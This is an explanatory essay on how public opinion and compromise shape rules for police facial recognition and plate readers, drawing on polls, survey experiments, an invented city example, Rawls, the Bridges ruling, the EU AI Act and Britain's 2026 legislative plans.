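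Some safeguards appeal to people on both sides. In a Rutgers-Eagleton poll of 1,400 New Jersey residents, people were split over plate readers, but 66% wanted the police to delete all the data after six months and 23% were against it, according to News 12 New Jersey's *Drivers in Wayne in on Rutgers-Eagleton Poll* (2026). Supporters lose little by this rule if most searches concern recent crimes, and it gives something to opponents even though they would presumably prefer to have no cameras.

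Polls that leave out such conditions can make people look more divided than they are. In a survey by Hanwha Vision America, which sells cameras, 77.9% of 1,000 adults supported plate readers. 98.3 FM The Word's *Public aid or public worry?* adds that 34.8% supported them only with strict rules and oversight, so about 43% supported them without that condition. Hanwha has an interest in reporting high support, but the gap between its result and the institute's 34.6% may also come from how each survey counted people whose support was conditional. Someone who wants plate readers only if outsiders audit them could count as a supporter in one poll and an opponent in the other.

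Making the technology more accurate is another way to win support. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox*, showed 1,008 Americans descriptions of AI systems and randomly varied four features: what the system did, how much humans controlled it, how accurate it was and who regulated it. Respondents rated their support from 1 to 5. These are the effects of some of those features, with the others averaged out:

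| Change in the description | Change in support |
|---|---|
| 99% correct instead of 85% | +0.39 |
| 90% correct instead of 85% | +0.11 |
| No human control instead of full human control | −0.13 |
| Government regulator instead of users or communities | +0.04, not significant |
| Industry regulator instead of users or communities | +0.02, not significant |

Accuracy clearly mattered more than the choice of regulator. Even allowing for chance, a government regulator is unlikely to have raised support by more than about 0.12 points. But every description included some kind of regulator, so the experiment did not test support without one, and its results are compatible with the popularity of independent audits. The results also combine five uses, only one of which was police surveillance. The others were armed drones, surgery, driverless cars and social media moderation.

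Improving accuracy may help less in the case of the van. The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from three million scans, whereas a 1% false alert rate would have produced 30,000. Further improvement could therefore prevent only a handful of mistakes a year.

### Arguments that make compromise harder

The way campaigners argue can also make agreement harder. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments with 4,756 American adults in total. Participants read messages opposing crime-surveillance technology or software that selects job applicants. Some messages used moral arguments and others used non-moral ones. For example, a moral argument against surveillance might be that it is wrong to treat every pedestrian as a suspect, while a non-moral one might be that each arrest costs too much.

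*Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* found that moral and non-moral messages both persuaded people. The moral messages also made people see the issue in more moral terms and made them less willing to compromise, both in what they said and in how they behaved. Non-moral messages made people see the issue in less moral terms. Exploratory analyses suggested that anger and disgust might drive the first effect, and that a belief that the technology was expensive might drive the second.

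A campaigner who wants a ban may think this an acceptable drawback. If scanning innocent people is seriously wrong, there is nothing good about being willing to accept a little of it. A campaigner who mainly wants shorter watchlists and independent audits might do better to begin with cost and effectiveness. All the messages opposed the technology, so the experiments do not show whether a moral argument in favour, such as a duty to protect women from attack, would make supporters equally stubborn. It probably would, since an attacker angers people at least as easily as a camera does.

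The same problem could affect exercises in moral imagination. A participant who pictures the police humiliating a wrongly identified teenager may become angry and less open to any plan that includes a van.

### A city where the average hides a minority

Suppose that a city of 100,000 adults is deciding whether to allow live facial recognition. About 10,000 of them live in Eastside, a district where the police expect to park the vans most often. A pollster asks people whether they could accept each of three plans, and they may accept more than one. The numbers are invented:

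| Plan | Eastside | Rest of the city | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vans anywhere, looking for anyone the police want | 20% | 70% | 65% |
| Vans only at the station and stadium, looking for suspects in serious violence | 60% | 68% | 67% |
| No vans | 65% | 35% | 38% |

If the council asks only about the first plan, it will find that 65% of residents accept it and may go ahead. The second plan does almost equally well citywide, but three times as many people in Eastside accept it. A poll that reported only citywide averages would give the council little reason to prefer the second plan.

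Averages can also hide strong feelings. If 60% of Eastside and 5% of everyone else strongly oppose the first plan, strong opponents make up only 10.5% of the city, even though they are a majority in the district that would have the most scans.

The choice of questions can have a similar effect. In August 2026 Seattle's chamber of commerce commissioned a poll in which 75% of respondents supported using CCTV after emergency calls and 74% supported cameras near major event venues. KIRO 7's *Poll Shows Broad Support for Seattle Surveillance Cameras* (2026) notes that the poll did not ask about residential neighbourhoods. The poll concerned ordinary CCTV, but if people in Seattle resemble those in the Home Office survey, it left out the places where support would have been lowest.

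### Accepting one rule for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that people with different religions and moral outlooks could support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. In the invented city, a shopkeeper might accept the second plan because it targets violent offenders. A privacy campaigner might accept it because it keeps the vans away from most streets, and an Eastside resident because it spares the district constant scanning. They do not have to agree on the relative importance of safety, privacy and equality.

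Rawls distinguished this from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that people keep only because they cannot get what they want. If the shopkeeper accepts the short watchlist only to win the vote, she will try to lengthen it after the next robbery. If she also thinks it unfair to scan a whole street for a minor thief, she has a reason to keep the limit even when her side is strong enough to remove it. Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a constitution, so applying his idea to police vans stretches it, but the distinction helps in judging how long an agreement is likely to last.

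Almost everyone involved in Britain's debate over facial recognition wants a new law, but they seem to want it for different reasons. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) calls for one because the technology is intrusive and has spread without specific legislation. The trade body techUK wants clear regulation to "establish and maintain public support". Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* asks for strict limits if the government decides to expand the technology, but calls on the Home Office to halt the rollout at least until further protections are in place.

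These organisations agree there should be a law but disagree about what it should allow. Statewatch considers safeguards second best. The reason techUK gives for wanting regulation would disappear if public support came to seem secure without it.

### What deliberation can add

People may agree on more if they have time to learn about the technology and talk to one another. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute brought together 50 members of the public as a Citizens' Biometrics Council to decide what is acceptable in the use of biometric technology. They attended a series of workshops and questioned experts with different views.

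The council asked for stronger legislation, an independent body to oversee biometrics, and minimum standards that a technology must meet before anyone uses it. Survey respondents choose similar conditions for using the technology, but council members had to hear objections and explain their views to people who disagreed.

The council's conclusions are not necessarily representative, because fifty people are too few to measure national opinion and the organisers chose the topics and the experts. People can also agree more easily on having an independent regulator than on whether it should let a van park outside a school.

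Random selection can make deliberation unfair to small groups. If the invented city chose 50 residents at random, it would expect five from Eastside but would have about a one-in-nine chance of getting two or fewer. It could recruit 15 Eastside residents instead. The assembly would then not mirror the population, so it should not decide by counting votes. It could list the conditions that each group needs, and the council would have to explain publicly why it rejected any of them.

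The British government has tried something similar on a small scale. In its response to the consultation on a new law, the Home Office says it considered a public dialogue with under-represented groups alongside its survey. Participants could influence ministers, who did not have to follow their views.

Ballots sometimes give voters more power by letting them refuse surveillance technology. In November 2026, voters in a couple of American communities rejected plate readers, according to *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box* (Lipton, 2026), published by a digital rights group. But a ballot would not have protected Eastside, because 65% of the city would have voted for the vans.

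### Protections that a majority cannot vote away

A city can also set some limits that an ordinary vote cannot remove, even if 90% of residents want to drop them. It might guarantee that nobody is arrested on the basis of a software match alone, that the police delete the scans of people who do not match, that anyone they stop can challenge the match, and that they never scan a crowd to record who attended a protest.

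Courts can enforce such limits. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man whose face South Wales Police had probably scanned while he was out shopping and again at a protest. The judges found that the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. They did not forbid live facial recognition, and their findings did not depend on how popular the cameras were.

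One objection is that somebody still has to decide which protections belong on the list, and judges may be no wiser than voters. Fixed limits can also restrict the people they are meant to help. A ban on cameras near places of worship would prevent a mosque from getting one after threats, even if its worshippers asked for it. It may therefore be better to protect people's ability to challenge a decision than to decide every camera location in advance.

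In Britain, Parliament can repeal any law, so no protection is completely safe from a majority. But a limit in an act of Parliament is harder to change than one in a code of practice, because amending an act takes a public debate and a vote. *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) recommends putting general rules, oversight and the main safeguards in the act and the details in secondary instruments, so that the law can keep up with the technology. However, a detail such as how serious an offence must be to put someone on a watchlist may determine how many people the police stop.

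American police chiefs have begun writing their own rules, a weaker kind of protection because the chief who writes a rule can usually drop it, and so can the next chief. The National Policing Institute's *Police Leaders Are Building Their Own License Plate Reader Safeguards* (2026) reports that leaders of 21 agencies said the backlash over plate readers had changed how they would adopt new technology.

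### The limits in European law

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has restricted live recognition since February 2025. Police may not use it in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
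- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the act lists, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if the application is rejected. Each member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and it may set stricter rules or allow no live recognition.

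These purposes are close to the ones that people in Britain accept most readily. The list of crimes includes murder, rape and terrorism but not ordinary fraud or antisocial behaviour, so the act is stricter than most of the Home Office's respondents would require. The act resembles the second plan in the invented city, but it also requires a judge's approval.

Statewatch warns Britain against copying the act, calling its safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The act does leave room for argument about what is "strictly necessary", and its rules are looser for searching recorded images than for scanning live ones. Police who may not scan a crowd live for a burglar, for example, might still be able to search the footage for him later.

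### What the British government plans

Britain has no act specifically about police facial recognition. The government announced one in the King's Speech in May 2026, but the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, was still settling the details afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of the "minimum, necessary" protections they wanted in June.

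The government published its plan on 4 November. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), an independent watchdog will oversee the police and could, in extreme cases, seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The software will have to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The police and businesses will each have their own legal code of practice. These measures are close to what the Citizens' Biometrics Council asked for.

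A rule requiring bias testing should be among the easiest to agree on, because mistakes that fall mainly on one group help neither the police nor the people they stop. The Record's *British officials seek to expand facial recognition tech use* reported that, in government tests, software used by British police was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its search results. The Home Office says a new algorithm for retrospective searches, which it describes as free of bias, will be available to forces from 2027.

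The planned limit on when police may use live recognition is much looser than the European one. Police must use it in a way that is proportionate and "intelligence led", which the Home Office says means only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. In a large city, that belief is almost always reasonable. If half of the 17,000 people on the Metropolitan Police's watchlist were spread evenly among London's nine million or so residents, a van that scanned 5,000 Londoners would scan about five people on the list by chance.

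At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, the police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The Home Office presents this as a success, and many people would agree. But the other 79 had apparently breached nothing, and the police stopped them because they were on the register. Routine checks like these would not fit any of the three European purposes unless the police had evidence of a specific threat.

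Judging whether a use is proportionate also requires evidence of what it achieves. The Home Office reports that fixed live cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in about six months, and that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than the year before. It gives no figure for similar areas without the cameras, so crime might have fallen anyway.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, and which safeguards will be in the act and which only in the code. He also asks who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. The government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament when he published these questions on 17 November, but it is paying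 to triple the number of vans.
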